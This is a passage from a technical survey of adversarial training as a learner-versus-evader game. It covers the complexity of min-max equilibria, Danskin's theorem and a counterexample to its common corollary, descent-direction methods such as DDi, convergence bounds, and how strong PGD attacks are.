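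*DACE* (2026) describes how training can drift from the equilibrium when the evader settles on a few successful kinds of attack or the learner forgets how to resist earlier ones. *CHASE* (2026) reports that the gain per training round shrank from 23 to 10 percentage points and interprets this as a sign of convergence. But the average convincingness of the evader's successful prompts also fell, from 4.79 to 2.38 out of 5, so the gains may have shrunk partly because the evader's attacks were weaker. Wen and colleagues consider an exact equilibrium generally intractable to compute for large language models, so they aim only to approximate one by training each player in turn against a fixed opponent.

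## Equilibria defined by what can be computed

A trained network is the output of an algorithm that ran for a limited time. If no algorithm can find a certain kind of equilibrium in that time, training will not reliably find it either, and the concept cannot explain how trained networks behave. Wen and colleagues accepted this limit in practice by settling for an approximate equilibrium between language models. Theorists have also measured how hard local equilibria are to find and defined weaker equilibria that an algorithm is guaranteed to reach.

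### Which approximate equilibria exist

*The Complexity of Constrained Min-Max Optimization* (Daskalakis, Skoulakis and Zampetakis, 2020) relaxes the local Nash equilibrium to an approximate local min-max equilibrium, a pair of strategies from which neither player can gain $\eta$ or more by moving alone a distance of at most $r$. Whether such a pair exists depends on the payoff's steepest slope $G$ and the fastest rate $\beta$ at which its gradient can change.

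| Distance $r$ | Do such pairs exist? | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| **Below $\eta/G$** | Every permitted pair qualifies | None |
| **Below $\sqrt{2\eta/\beta}$** | Always | PPAD-complete to find one |
| **Comparable to the whole strategy set** | Not always | NP-hard to decide whether one exists |

The equilibrium in the middle row exists by Brouwer's theorem, which guarantees that a GDA step followed by projection onto the feasible set leaves some pair of strategies unchanged. At that pair, neither player can gain to first order, so any gain from moving a distance $r$ comes from curvature and is at most $\beta r^2/2$, which is less than $\eta$.

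These equilibria can be very weak. Suppose the learner picks $x$ and the evader picks $y$, both between 0 and 1, and the payoff is $(x-y)^2$. With $\eta=0.01$, the pair $x=y=1/2$ is an equilibrium for every $r$ below 0.1, even though it minimizes the evader's payoff. The evader could raise its payoff from 0 to 1/4 by moving to $y=0$ or $y=1$.

### PPAD and the role of coupled constraints

PPAD is a class of search problems whose solutions always exist but may be hard to find. The standard example is End-of-the-Line. Imagine $2^{100}$ numbered pages, where each page lists at most one next page and at most one previous page, so the pages form chains and loops. A short program computes the entries on any page, and we know one page that starts a chain. That chain must end somewhere because there are finitely many pages. The task is to find its end, or any other page that starts or ends a chain.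 Following the chain at a billion pages per second could take 40 trillion years.

A problem is in PPAD if it can be efficiently translated into this puzzle, and PPAD-hard if the puzzle can be efficiently translated into it. A problem that meets both conditions is PPAD-complete, such as finding a Nash equilibrium of a finite general-sum game. Nobody has found an efficient algorithm for a PPAD-complete problem or proved that none exists.

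Without relying on this conjecture, Daskalakis and colleagues also proved that if an algorithm can only query the payoff's value and gradient at chosen points, it needs a number of queries exponential in at least one of $1/\eta$, $\beta$, $G$ and the dimension $d$. For minimizing a single function, the number of queries grows only in proportion to $\beta/\eta$. This is because gradient descent lowers the loss with each step and a bounded loss can fall only so many times, whereas GDA has no quantity that must keep falling.

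Their hardness proof has a limitation that matters for prediction games. It requires coupled constraints, under which one player's choice restricts what the other may choose. Bernasconi and Castiglioni (2026), in *The Complexity of Min-Max Optimization with Product Constraints*, explain why such constraints help. The earlier proofs use payoffs of the form

$$f(x,y)=F(x)^\top(x-y),$$

where $F$ encodes a PPAD-hard problem, and force $x$ and $y$ to stay close together. The learner's slope is $F(x)$ plus a term proportional to $x-y$, which the coupling keeps small, so any equilibrium solves the hard problem. Coupling can create hardness by itself. According to *Improved Hardness Results for Min-Max Optimization with Coupled Constraints* (2024), the problem is PPAD-hard even when the payoff is bilinear.

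In adversarial training, the allowed changes to an image do not depend on the network's weights. The 2020 result therefore did not settle the learner–evader game.

### Hardness with separate strategy sets

Bernasconi and Castiglioni closed this gap in February 2026 by proving that the problem is PPAD-hard even when each player independently chooses $d$ numbers between 0 and 1, and even when $1/\eta$, $\beta$ and $G$ grow only polynomially with $d$.

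The obstacle was that the players have opposite interests, so if one gains by copying the other, the other gains by moving away. Bernasconi and Castiglioni therefore use the distance between the players to encode the values in a circuit, which the payoff simulates. Each player has a block of numbers for each node of the circuit. A large distance between the two players' blocks represents 1, and a small distance represents 0. At an equilibrium, either every gate works, which solves a PPAD-hard circuit problem, or a faulty gate gives the solution to a second PPAD-hard problem built into the payoff.

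Within months, *Min-Max Optimization Requires Exponentially Many Queries* (Bernasconi, Castiglioni and colleagues, 2026) proved an exponential lower bound on queries for separate strategy sets, even with unlimited computation between queries. In June, *The Complexity of Min-Max Optimization for Quadratic Polynomials* (Bernasconi, Castiglioni and colleagues, 2026) showed that PPAD-hardness still holds for quadratic payoffs in which each variable appears in at most three terms.

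Anagnostides, Panageas and colleagues (2026), in *The Computational Complexity of Team Zero-Sum Games*, independently proved the quadratic result. They also studied games between two teams whose members share a payoff but randomize independently. Finding a Nash equilibrium in these games is PPAD-complete, even with two players on each side. Rathbun and colleagues could still solve a linear program for a mixture of defences because a single learner chose all the probabilities together.

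The most recent result, *CLS Hardness of 2D Min-Max Optimization with Product Constraints* (Kalavasis, Patsilinakos and colleagues, 2026), concerns the smallest possible game, in which each player picks one number. It shows that a deterministic algorithm needs on the order of $1/\sqrt\eta$ queries to find an $\eta$-approximate fixed point of GDA, so making the answer 100 times as accurate takes about 10 times as many queries in the worst case. The paper also proves hardness for CLS, a class contained in PPAD that includes finding stationary points of a single function to very high precision.

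These results depend on the limits on the players' choices. Without them, a stationary point of a quadratic payoff would just be a solution of linear equations. Similarly, Mangoubi and Vishnoi (2020), in *Greedy Adversarial Equilibrium*, note that for bounded smooth payoffs, if both players may choose any real numbers and $r$ is small enough, a local minimum of the payoff over both players' choices jointly is also an approximate local min-max equilibrium. Both players could therefore descend the payoff, even though the evader wants to raise it, and still reach such an equilibrium. This method fails at the edge of a strategy set, where descent and ascent lead to different points.

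The problem becomes tractable if the payoff is concave in the evader's choice. Algorithms can then find an approximate stationary point with a number of queries polynomial in $d$ and $1/\eta$. In adversarial training, the payoff usually lacks this concavity.

### An evader who can only climb

Mangoubi and Vishnoi make equilibrium reachable by limiting the evader's search to greedy paths that start from its current attack $y$. At each point where such a path is smooth, the payoff must not fall faster than $\eta$ per unit of distance. It must also either rise faster than $\eta$ or have upward curvature above $\sqrt{\kappa\eta}$, where $\kappa$ bounds how fast the Hessian can change. The curvature condition lets the evader leave a minimum or a saddle point, where the slope is zero.

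Let $g(x,y)$ be the highest payoff that the evader can reach from $y$ in this way when the learner plays $x$. A greedy adversarial equilibrium $(x^*,y^*)$ has two properties:

- The attack $y^*$ is an approximate local maximum of $f(x^*,\cdot)$. Its slope is at most $\eta$ and its upward curvature at most $\sqrt{\kappa\eta}$ in every direction.
- The choice $x^*$ is an approximate local minimum of $g(\cdot,y^*)$.

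The function $g$ can jump when a small change in $x$ opens or closes a path. Mangoubi and Vishnoi therefore apply the second condition to a smoothed version,

$$S(x)=\mathbb E_{\zeta}\big[\min\{g(x+\sigma\zeta,y^*),\,g(x^*,y^*)\}\big],$$

where $\zeta$ is a standard Gaussian vector and $\sigma$ sets the amount of smoothing. The slope of $S$ at $x^*$ must be at most $\eta$, and its curvature at least $-\sqrt\eta$ in every direction.

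The paper proves that such an equilibrium exists whenever the payoff is bounded and twice continuously differentiable, its Hessian changes at a bounded rate, and $\sigma\le1/\sqrt{\eta d}$. The paper's algorithm finds one from any starting point with probability at least 9/10. The number of evaluations it needs of the payoff and of the evader's gradient and Hessian is polynomial in $d$, $1/\eta$, $1/\sigma$, $\kappa$ and the bound on the payoff.

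The algorithm works because the payoff at the end of the evader's climb keeps falling. In each round, the learner looks for a change in $x$ that lowers this payoff by at least a fixed amount $\gamma$. The evader then makes the climb and starts the next round from where it stopped. Another climb from there wouldn't raise the payoff, so the evader's move doesn't undo the learner's progress. If the payoff lies between $-b$ and $b$, the process ends within $2b/\gamma$ rounds.

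The game with payoff $\sin(x+y)$ has greedy adversarial equilibria but no exact local Nash equilibrium. Whatever the learner does, an evader who climbs can reach a payoff of 1 from any starting point, so every pair with $x+y=\pi/2$ is a greedy adversarial equilibrium. The definition excludes pairs where the evader's payoff is at its minimum, although they satisfy the first-order conditions.

Such an equilibrium protects the learner against an evader who starts from $y^*$ and keeps climbing, but it may give no protection against one who starts elsewhere. The earlier payoff $0.2xy-\cos y$ gives an example when the same idea is applied to bounded choices, with $x$ between −1 and 1. If the evader starts near $y=\pi$, the learner's best choice is $x=-1$, and the evader's climb ends at a payoff of 0.39. But an evader who starts near $-\pi$ reaches 1.65, a point that the first evader could reach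 only by passing through lower payoffs. With $x=0$, the learner's loss could never have exceeded 1.

The theorem also does not apply directly to ordinary adversarial training. It assumes that both players can choose any real vectors, but adversarial training puts a hard limit on the evader's choices. It requires second derivatives, which ReLU networks lack at their kinks.

### Small regret against recent attacks

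Hazan, Singh and Zhang (2017), in *Efficient Regret Minimization in Non-Convex Games*, keep the evader's choices unrestricted but ask less of the learner. In their setting the learner makes a choice $x_t$ in each round $t$ and then sees that round's loss function $f_t$. The usual measure of success is regret, the learner's total loss minus the total loss of the best fixed choice in hindsight. Minimizing regret is intractable for non-convex losses, because it includes finding a global minimum. Hazan and colleagues replace it with local regret:

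$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left\|\nabla_{\!\text{proj}}F_t(x_t)\right\|^2,\qquad F_t(x)=\frac1w\sum_{j=0}^{w-1}f_{t-j}(x).$$

Here $F_t$ averages the last $w$ losses, and $\nabla_{\!\text{proj}}$ is the projected gradient, which ignores slopes that point out of the strategy set. A small local regret means the learner usually could not have reduced its recent average loss much by changing its strategy slightly.

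The averaging is necessary. If an opponent tosses a coin each round to choose between the losses $x$ and $-x$, the learner cannot predict the slope, and without averaging ($w=1$) its local regret grows in proportion to $T$. With a longer window, each new loss has a weight of only $1/w$.

After each round of the algorithm, the learner takes gradient steps on the average of the last $w$ losses until the projected gradient is at most $G/w$. In the next round, one loss enters the average and one leaves it. This changes the gradient by at most $2G/w$, so the projected gradient never exceeds $3G/w$. The algorithm takes on the order of $Tw^2$ gradient evaluations over $T$ rounds.

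If both players use the algorithm, they reach a smoothed local equilibrium, in which each player's loss, averaged over the other's last $w$ choices, has a small projected gradient. The players need a window $w$ of about $3G/\eta$ and on the order of $1/\eta^3$ gradient evaluations to bring both gradients below $\eta$. *Regret minimization in stochastic non-convex learning via a proximal-gradient approach* (2020) extends the approach to stochastic learning.

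The resulting protection covers past attacks. Suppose the learner chooses $x$ and the evader chooses $y$, both between −2 and 2, and the learner loses $xy$. If both alternate between 1 and −1 in step, each player's last $w$ choices average to zero for any even $w$. The slope each player faces is therefore zero, and the pair is an exact smoothed local equilibrium. But the learner loses 1 in every round, and an evader who saw its current choice could make it lose 2. The learner would never lose anything if it chose $x=0$.

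This kind of guarantee is useful when new attacks resemble recent ones. Hazan and colleagues relate it to a method for stabilizing GANs that trains the generator against stored copies of its past opponents. A malware detector trained on a library of recent attacks would have a similar guarantee, but only for small changes to its weights, and it could still do badly on an attack outside the library.

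### Φ-equilibria

*On Tractable Φ-Equilibria in Non-Concave Games* (2024) objects that the equilibrium of Hazan and colleagues does not refer to a distribution over the players' strategies, and that it is unclear how players who learn independently would reach it. The second objection matters less in adversarial training, where the learner runs both players itself. A Φ-equilibrium avoids both problems. It is a joint distribution over pairs $(x,y)$, together with a set $\Phi$ of rules that a player might use to change its strategy. For every rule $\varphi$ available to the learner and every rule $\psi$ available to the evader,

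$$\mathbb E f(x,\psi(y))-\eta\ \le\ \mathbb E f(x,y)\ \le\ \mathbb E f(\varphi(x),y)+\eta.$$

Every mixed Nash equilibrium is a $\Phi$-equilibrium for any $\Phi$, so $\Phi$-equilibria exist whenever the payoff is continuous and the strategy sets are compact. How much they guarantee depends on which rules $\Phi$ contains.

Suppose $\Phi$ contains every rule of the form "always play this strategy instead". In a zero-sum game, the inequalities then imply that if the learner draws $x$ at random from the joint distribution, its worst-case expected loss is within $2\eta$ of that of the best possible mixture. This guarantee holds against any evader who does not see the draw. But checking such rules requires searching for global optima, which is intractable for networks.

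If the rules allow only small changes, gradient steps are enough. Consider rules that shift a player's strategy by a fixed vector $v$ of length at most $r$. The learner takes steps $x_{t+1}=x_t-\alpha\nabla_x f(x_t,y_t)$ for $T$ rounds, and we assume that it stays inside a region of diameter $D$ without touching the edge. The gradients it has followed then add up to $(x_1-x_{T+1})/\alpha$, because all the intermediate positions cancel. The average gain from shifting every $x_t$ by $-v$ is therefore at most

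$$\frac{v^\top(x_1-x_{T+1})}{\alpha T}+\frac{\beta r^2}{2}\ \le\ \frac{rD}{\alpha T}+\frac{\beta r^2}{2}.$$

The same calculation works for the evader. Each player computes one gradient per round. After about $2D/(\alpha\beta r)$ rounds, the two terms are equal and the uniform distribution over all the pairs played is an approximate Φ-equilibrium. The paper on Φ-equilibria proves that such independent gradient dynamics converge efficiently for local changes in non-concave games.

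The same curvature term, $\beta r^2/2$, guaranteed the existence of approximate local min-max equilibria. Finding a single pair that meets this tolerance is PPAD-hard, but gradient steps can come close to meeting it on average over many pairs. The players may cycle forever, as long as their gradients cancel out over time.

The alternating players illustrate a drawback of averaging. Putting equal weight on $(1,1)$ and $(-1,-1)$ gives an exact Φ-equilibrium for small shifts, because a shift that helps the learner in one pair hurts it equally in the other. If $\Phi$ also included the rule "change the sign of $x$", the learner could lower its loss from 1 to −1. A learner with a Φ-equilibrium is therefore protected on average against an evader who modifies its past attacks using the rules in $\Phi$, but it has no guarantee for any single network drawn from the distribution.

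### Worst cases and trained networks

The hardness results concern worst-case payoffs, which may look nothing like the loss of a trained network. Ordinary training is also hard in the worst case. Mangoubi and Vishnoi cite a proof that getting within a fixed distance of the lowest squared loss is NP-hard even for networks of depth two, yet people routinely train much deeper networks successfully. Patel and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis also proved fast convergence to an equilibrium for some games between very wide networks.

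The quadratic results weaken this objection by showing that hardness doesn't require complicated payoffs, but they don't remove it. The proofs choose the quadratic's coefficients so that it simulates a circuit, whereas a network's loss depends on its data and architecture. None of the proofs shows that training on real images or programs produces such a payoff.

The required precision also matters. The proofs need a tolerance that shrinks as the dimension grows, and a network may have millions of weights. A learner might accept a fixed tolerance, such as a gain of at most 0.01 for the evader. Anagnostides and colleagues leave open the complexity of team zero-sum games at a fixed tolerance.

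Bernasconi and Castiglioni suggest that computational hardness is a fundamental reason why GANs and adversarial training are difficult to train. The theorem is compatible with this explanation but is not evidence that it applies in any particular case. Instability can also come from the choice of algorithm. For example, GDA moves away from the solution of the game with payoff $xy$, which other methods solve easily. Unless PPAD problems turn out to be easy, the theorem rules out an efficient method that works for every smooth payoff. A proof that adversarial training finds a local equilibrium must therefore use some special property of the networks or the data.

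### Security against a limited evader

The equilibria that algorithms can reach may not describe a real evader, because they restrict how the evader searches for an attack. After release, an evader need not start from the learner's last training attack, avoid steps that lower the learner's loss, or reuse old alterations. An evader who edits programs may not even have a continuous path to follow.

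Mangoubi and Vishnoi defend their limited evader by pointing out that real adversaries may be algorithms, and that cryptography also assumes computationally bounded adversaries. The comparison is imperfect because cryptographers usually assume that an attacker can run any efficient algorithm, whereas the greedy evader is restricted to one kind of search. An efficient attacker could, for example, restart the search from 1,000 random points, which takes only about 1,000 times as long. In the cosine game, even one restart on the other side of the valley would raise the learner's loss from 0.39 to 1.65.

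A guarantee against evaders who climb the loss would also cover stronger evaders if every climb ended at nearly the same loss. Mądry and colleagues found this pattern on several images by restarting the climb, but the learner would need it to hold for the final network and every input that matters. Otherwise, the guarantee shows that training has reached a stable point, and the learner still has to measure or bound the robust loss separately.

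## Whether adversarial training descends the robust loss

After each attack, adversarial training takes a gradient step on the altered inputs as if they were ordinary training data. A small enough step lowers the loss on those inputs. But the robust loss $\rho$ depends on the worst alterations for the new weights, which can differ from those just used in training. The step may therefore lower the loss on those inputs and still raise $\rho$.

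### Danskin's theorem

The usual reason for expecting $\rho$ to fall is a theorem that Danskin published in the 1960s, which Dong and colleagues call the theoretical foundation of adversarial training. It makes three assumptions:

- The set of permitted alterations is non-empty and compact.
- The payoff $f(\theta,\delta)$ is continuous, and it is differentiable in $\theta$ for every fixed $\delta$.
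- The gradient $\nabla_\theta f(\theta,\delta)$ is continuous in $\theta$ and $\delta$ together.

Let $W(\theta)$ be the set of all worst alterations at $\theta$, which may contain more than one. The theorem gives the directional derivative of $\rho$, the rate at which it changes when the weights start to move in a direction $h$:

$$\rho'(\theta;h)=\lim_{t\downarrow0}\frac{\rho(\theta+th)-\rho(\theta)}{t}=\max_{\delta\in W(\theta)}h^\top\nabla_\theta f(\theta,\delta).$$

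After a very small change in the weights, the new worst alteration must be one that was already worst or nearly so. When several alterations tie for worst, $\rho$ changes at the rate of the one whose payoff rises fastest. If there is only one worst alteration $\delta^*$, then $\rho$ is differentiable at $\theta$ and its gradient is $\nabla_\theta f(\theta,\delta^*)$. The learner can then compute the gradient as if the attack were fixed, and a small enough step against it lowers $\rho$.

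Ordinary networks do not meet all the assumptions. Mądry and colleagues acknowledge that ReLU units and max-pooling, which keeps only the largest of several neighbouring values, put kinks in the loss, and that PGD finds only approximate maximizers. They respond that the kinks form a set of measure zero, so training should not run into them in practice. For an attack that stops at a local maximum, they consider a smaller perturbation set in which that maximum is global, and argue that the training step makes progress against an evader limited to that set.

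### The false corollary

Mądry and colleagues drew a stronger conclusion from the theorem, which does not require the worst alteration to be unique. Let $\bar\delta$ be any worst alteration and let $g=\nabla_\theta f(\theta,\bar\delta)$. Their corollary states that if $g$ is not zero, then $-g$ is a descent direction for $\rho$. To prove it, they put $h=g$ into the formula:

$$\rho'(\theta;g)=\max_{\delta\in W(\theta)}g^\top\nabla_\theta f(\theta,\delta)\ \ge\ g^\top g>0.$$

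This proves that $\rho$ rises when the weights move along $g$. If $\rho$ were differentiable, it would have to fall in the opposite direction. But a maximum of several functions can rise in both directions, as $|x|$ does at zero. The derivative that the proof needs is

$$\rho'(\theta;-g)=-\min_{\delta\in W(\theta)}g^\top\nabla_\theta f(\theta,\delta).$$

This is negative only if $g$ has a positive inner product with the gradient at every worst alteration. The corollary shows this only for $\bar\delta$.

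Other papers relied on the same reasoning. *TEAM* (2020), which proposes a different attack, repeats the claim that the gradient at the inner maximum gives a descent direction. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) equates the gradient of the robust loss with the gradient of the loss at one worst alteration, without requiring that alteration to be unique, though it notes that Danskin's theorem does not strictly apply when the attack is inexact.

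Latorre, Krawczuk and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Actual Descent Directions for Adversarial Training*, gave a counterexample to the corollary in which a descent step using the gradient at an optimal attack raises the robust loss, whatever the learning rate.

A small game shows how this happens. The learner has two parameters, $a$ and $b$, the evader picks $d$ between −1 and 1, and the payoff is

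$$b+a(0.5+1.5d).$$

At $(a,b)=(0,0)$ the payoff is zero for every $d$, so every $d$ is a worst case. The gradient with respect to $(a,b)$ is $(0.5+1.5d,\,1)$. Suppose the attack returns $d=1$, where the gradient is $(2,1)$. A gradient descent step with step size $s$ moves the learner to $(-2s,-s)$. The payoff at $d=1$ falls from 0 to $-5s$, but the payoff at $d=-1$ rises to $s$. The robust loss therefore rises from 0 to $s$ for any $s>0$.

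Training on any $d$ above 1/3 or below −2/3 also raises the robust loss, and these values make up half the interval. The argument about a smaller perturbation set doesn't help, because the step lowers the loss against an evader who must keep $d$ close to 1, but the real evader can switch to −1.

Volkan Cevher, who co-wrote both the Latorre and Robey papers, uses a simpler example in a lecture. With the payoff $xd$ and $d$ between −1 and 1, the robust loss is $|x|$. At $x=0$ the gradient for $d=1$ is 1, and a step against it raises the loss, but any other step would too, because the learner is already at the minimum. In the game with two parameters, a descent direction exists, but the gradient at $d=1$ does not give it.

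#### How much do ties matter?

Exact ties between conflicting attacks are rare among all possible weights, because under Danskin's assumptions $\rho$ is locally Lipschitz and therefore differentiable almost everywhere. *Assisting the Adversary to Improve GAN Training* (2020) notes that these assumptions do not guarantee a gradient at every $\theta$. It proves that if both $\rho$ and $f(\cdot,\delta^*)$ are differentiable at $\theta$, any worst alteration $\delta^*$ gives the correct gradient. The difference $\rho(\theta')-f(\theta',\delta^*)$ is never negative and equals zero at $\theta'=\theta$, so it has a minimum there. Its gradient at that point is therefore zero, and the two gradients agree.

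Near a tie, though, the step has to be short to lower the robust loss. If the learner in the small game starts at $a=0.01$ instead of 0, the worst case is $d=1$ and its gradient is correct, but a step with $s$ above 0.03 moves the learner so far past the tie that the robust loss rises. A learner who minimizes a maximum also tends to move towards ties, so this problem may arise more often during training than at random weights.

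Measurements on networks suggest that near-ties are common. In the restart experiments of Mądry and colleagues, alterations with nearly equal losses were about as far apart as random points in the perturbation set, and the angles between them were close to 90°. In a similar plot by Cevher, alterations from different starting points stay well apart.

These measurements concern the alterations, but the counterexample depends on the gradients with respect to the weights. Different alterations don't prevent descent if they produce similar gradients. With the payoff $\theta d^2$ and a positive $\theta$, for example, the alterations $d = -1$ and $d = 1$ are tied, but both give the gradient 1. The robust loss is also an average over many inputs, so the step may still be a descent step if only a few inputs have conflicting attacks.

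### A descent direction from several attacks

The learner can avoid the problem by combining the gradients of all the worst alterations. Take the convex hull of these gradients, which contains all their weighted averages, and let $v$ be its shortest vector. For every gradient $g$ in the hull,

$$v^\top g\ge\|v\|^2,$$

because otherwise a short move from $v$ towards $g$ would give a shorter vector. Danskin's formula then gives $\rho'(\theta;-v)\le-\|v\|^2$. So if $v$ is not zero, a small enough step against it lowers $\rho$. If $v$ is zero, no direction has a negative directional derivative.

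In the small game the hull is the line segment from $(-1,1)$ to $(2,1)$. The shortest vector on this segment is $(0,1)$, which is one third of the gradient at $d=1$ plus two thirds of the gradient at $d=-1$. A step of size $s$ in the opposite direction takes the learner to $(0,-s)$ and lowers the robust loss to $-s$.

Latorre and colleagues turned this idea into a training method called Danskin's Descent Direction (DDi). A network has too many possible alterations to consider them all, so DDi works with a finite number $M$. *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* (2024), which describes the method for text classifiers, sets out how it combines them. In outline, each update proceeds as follows:

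1. Find $M$ adversarial alterations.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights at each one.
3. Find the non-negative weights, adding up to 1, whose combination of these gradients gives the steepest descent.
4. Update the network with the combined gradient.

This requires $M$ gradients with respect to the weights, while ordinary adversarial training needs one. It can also fail if the $M$ attacks are too similar. For example, if the attacks in the small game find only $d=0.5$ and $d=1$, the shortest combination is $(1.25,1)$, and a step against it raises the robust loss by $0.25s$.

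Latorre and colleagues found that DDi gave better directions than PGD. On CIFAR10, training with DDi was more stable, and robustness rose faster in the early stages. This advantage appeared in networks with smooth activation functions and without batch normalization, which rescales the values inside a network using their averages over the current batch. Ordinary PGD training still did better for networks with ReLU units and batch normalization. Latorre and colleagues write that current theory cannot explain why.

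ReLU units violate the differentiability assumption of Danskin's theorem. With batch normalization, the usual formula for the robust loss no longer applies, because the loss on one image during training depends on the other images in the batch and the evader's problem therefore doesn't separate into one problem per image. So an accurate descent direction for the idealized loss may not be the best direction for the network people actually train.

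DDi's advantage also comes early in training. Lowering the robust loss faster at first does not guarantee a more robust network at the end, and the results show that DDi does not produce one in the common setting of ReLU networks with batch normalization.

### Convergence without descent at every step

The counterexample proves that one step can raise the robust loss, but training may still succeed, because some methods converge without lowering the loss at every step.

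In the small game, the payoff is linear in $(a,b)$ for every $d$, so the robust loss is convex. The gradient $g$ at any worst case satisfies

$$\rho(\theta')\ge\rho(\theta)+g^\top(\theta'-\theta)\quad\text{for every }\theta'.$$

If the payoff is convex in the parameters, one exact maximizer is enough to give a subgradient of the maximum. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019) uses this form of Danskin's theorem.

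Continuing the small game with steps of size $s$ shows the effect:

| Step | Attack | Parameters afterwards | Robust loss afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | $d=1$ | $(-2s,-s)$ | $s$ |
| **2** | $d=-1$ | $(-s,-2s)$ | $-s$ |
| **3** | $d=-1$ | $(0,-3s)$ | $-3s$ |

The first step raises the loss, but the evader then switches to $d=-1$, and the next two steps lower the loss by more than the first raised it. The three gradients average to $(0,1)$, the direction DDi would find in one step. After three steps, both methods have reached the same point.

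For convex losses with a minimizer $\theta^*$, a short calculation explains why this works in general. If every gradient has length at most $G$, a step of size $\alpha$ gives

$$\|\theta_{t+1}-\theta^*\|^2\le\|\theta_t-\theta^*\|^2-2\alpha\big(\rho(\theta_t)-\rho(\theta^*)\big)+\alpha^2G^2.$$

A step brings the learner closer to the minimizer whenever the current loss exceeds the minimum by more than $\alpha G^2/2$, even if the step raises the loss. Smaller steps can bring the loss closer to the minimum.

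#### Approximate attacks and non-convex networks

Network losses are not convex in the weights, and real attacks are not exact. Jin and colleagues prove a convergence theorem that allows for both. They assume that the payoff is smooth, meaning that its gradient changes at a rate of at most $\beta$, and that its slope is at most $G$. The evader's attack in each round only has to come within $\eta$ of the highest possible payoff.

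Because the loss is smooth, adding $\frac\beta2\|\theta\|^2$ to the robust loss $\rho$ makes it convex, a property that Jin and colleagues call weak convexity. The gradient at an exact worst alteration then satisfies the subgradient inequality up to an error of $\frac\beta2\|\theta'-\theta\|^2$, which is small when $\theta'$ is close to $\theta$.

The next difficulty is how to measure progress. For a smooth loss, a short gradient indicates that the learner is close to a stationary point. This fails for a loss with kinks. The slope of $|x|$ is 1 or −1 everywhere except at zero, so it doesn't shrink as $x$ approaches the minimum. Jin and colleagues therefore use the Moreau envelope, a smoothed version of the robust loss:

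$$\rho_\lambda(\theta)=\min_{\theta'}\left[\rho(\theta')+\frac1{2\lambda}\|\theta-\theta'\|^2\right],\qquad \lambda<\frac1\beta.$$

The envelope at $\theta$ is the minimum, over all points, of the loss plus a penalty for distance from $\theta$. For $|x|$, it equals $x^2/(2\lambda)$ when $|x|\le\lambda$, so its slope there is $x/\lambda$, which shrinks to zero at the minimum. In general, if the envelope's gradient at $\theta$ has length $u$, then some point at distance $\lambda u$ has a subgradient of $\rho$ no longer than $u$. A short gradient of the envelope therefore means the learner is close to a nearly stationary point of the robust loss.

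In the algorithm of Jin and colleagues, the learner takes a step of size $\alpha=c/\sqrt{T+1}$ against the gradient at each approximate attack. At the end, it picks one of the visited settings of the weights at random. Call that setting $\bar\theta$, and let $\Delta=\rho_{1/(2\beta)}(\theta_0)-\min\rho$ be the initial gap. Their theorem states that

$$\mathbb E\left\|\nabla\rho_{1/(2\beta)}(\bar\theta)\right\|^2\le\frac{2\left(\Delta+\beta G^2c^2\right)}{c\sqrt{T+1}}+4\beta\eta.$$

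The first term shrinks as training continues, but the second, which comes from the inaccuracy of the attacks, does not. If $\beta=1$ and $\eta=0.01$, for instance, the bound on the squared gradient approaches 0.04, so the gradient's typical length is at most 0.2. Lowering that 0.2 to 0.02 requires attacks that are 100 times as accurate.

The proof replaces descent of $\rho$ by approximate descent of its envelope. With $\lambda=1/(2\beta)$, each step satisfies

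$$\rho_\lambda(\theta_{t+1})\le\rho_\lambda(\theta_t)-\frac\alpha2\|\nabla\rho_\lambda(\theta_t)\|^2+2\alpha\beta\eta+\alpha^2\beta G^2.$$

The envelope therefore falls when its gradient is large enough to outweigh the errors from inexact attacks and from the step size. Summing these inequalities gives the theorem. In the small game, the envelope's gradient at $(0,0)$ is $(0,1)$ for any $\lambda$, the same vector that DDi finds. The step to $(-2s,-s)$ raises $\rho$ by $s$ but lowers the envelope when $s<\lambda/2$.

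An attack can come close to the highest payoff and still give a gradient with the wrong sign. The theorem still holds because this happens only where the learner has little left to gain. In the earlier game with payoff $0.2xy-\cos y$, the attacks near $\pi$ and $-\pi$ give the learner gradients of opposite sign. Their payoffs differ by about $0.4\pi|x|$, so an attack accurate to within $\eta$ can be near the wrong one of these points only if $|x|$ is below about $0.8\eta$. At the minimum, $x=0$, the slopes for the two attacks average to zero, so the point is stationary for $\rho$ even though the payoff has a nonzero slope there under either attack.

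#### Where the theorem falls short for networks

The smoothness assumption excludes ReLU networks. *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* (2023) discusses a version of Danskin's theorem for payoffs with kinks, which also needs at least one optimal attack to give a subgradient. It warns that a non-optimal attack can give a zero gradient and halt training. For example, with the payoff $\theta d^2$ and $\theta>0$, an attack that starts at $d=0$ never moves, because the slope in $d$ is zero. The learner's gradient there is also zero, although the robust loss is $\theta$ and reducing $\theta$ would lower it.

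The theorem also uses the exact gradient over all the data, while training estimates it from small batches. *Revisiting Outer Optimization in Adversarial Training* reports that adversarial training has longer and more variable gradients than ordinary training, which slows the usual optimizer. It proposes ENGM, a method that regulates how much each example contributes to the batch gradient. Longer gradients weaken the bound of Jin and colleagues even when the gradients are exact. With the best choice of $c$, the bound's first term is $4G\sqrt{\beta\Delta/(T+1)}$, so if $G$ doubles, the learner needs four times as many steps for the same guarantee.

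The theorem rules out the kind of endless cycling that can occur with GDA, but it doesn't guarantee that the final network will be robust, because a nearly stationary point can still have a high robust loss.

### Does PGD find strong enough attacks?

The theorem of Jin and colleagues requires the attack's average loss to be within $\eta$ of the maximum. PGD may therefore fall far short of the maximum loss on a few inputs, as long as the average shortfall stays small. Measuring this shortfall requires the true maximum, which is usually impractical to compute for a large network.

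Mądry and colleagues observed that the loss on attacked training images fell steadily during training, and took this as evidence that they were solving the original problem. But they measured the loss that PGD found, which is only a lower bound on the robust loss. Their own results show that such a measure can be misleading when the attack is weak. A wide CIFAR10 network trained against a one-step attack had 95.1% accuracy under that attack, higher than its 90.3% accuracy on clean images. Its accuracy under seven-step PGD was 0.0%, so it had learned to resist the training attack without becoming robust.

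PGD is a much stronger attack, but with the settings used in training it also missed some errors. The wide CIFAR10 network trained with seven-step PGD had 50.0% accuracy under the same attack and 45.8% under a 20-step version. Other settings did not lower its accuracy much further. On MNIST, accuracy was 93.2% under a single run of 40 steps, 90.4% with 20 restarts, and 89.3% under the strongest attack. So a single run like those used in training missed errors on at least 3.9% of the test images.

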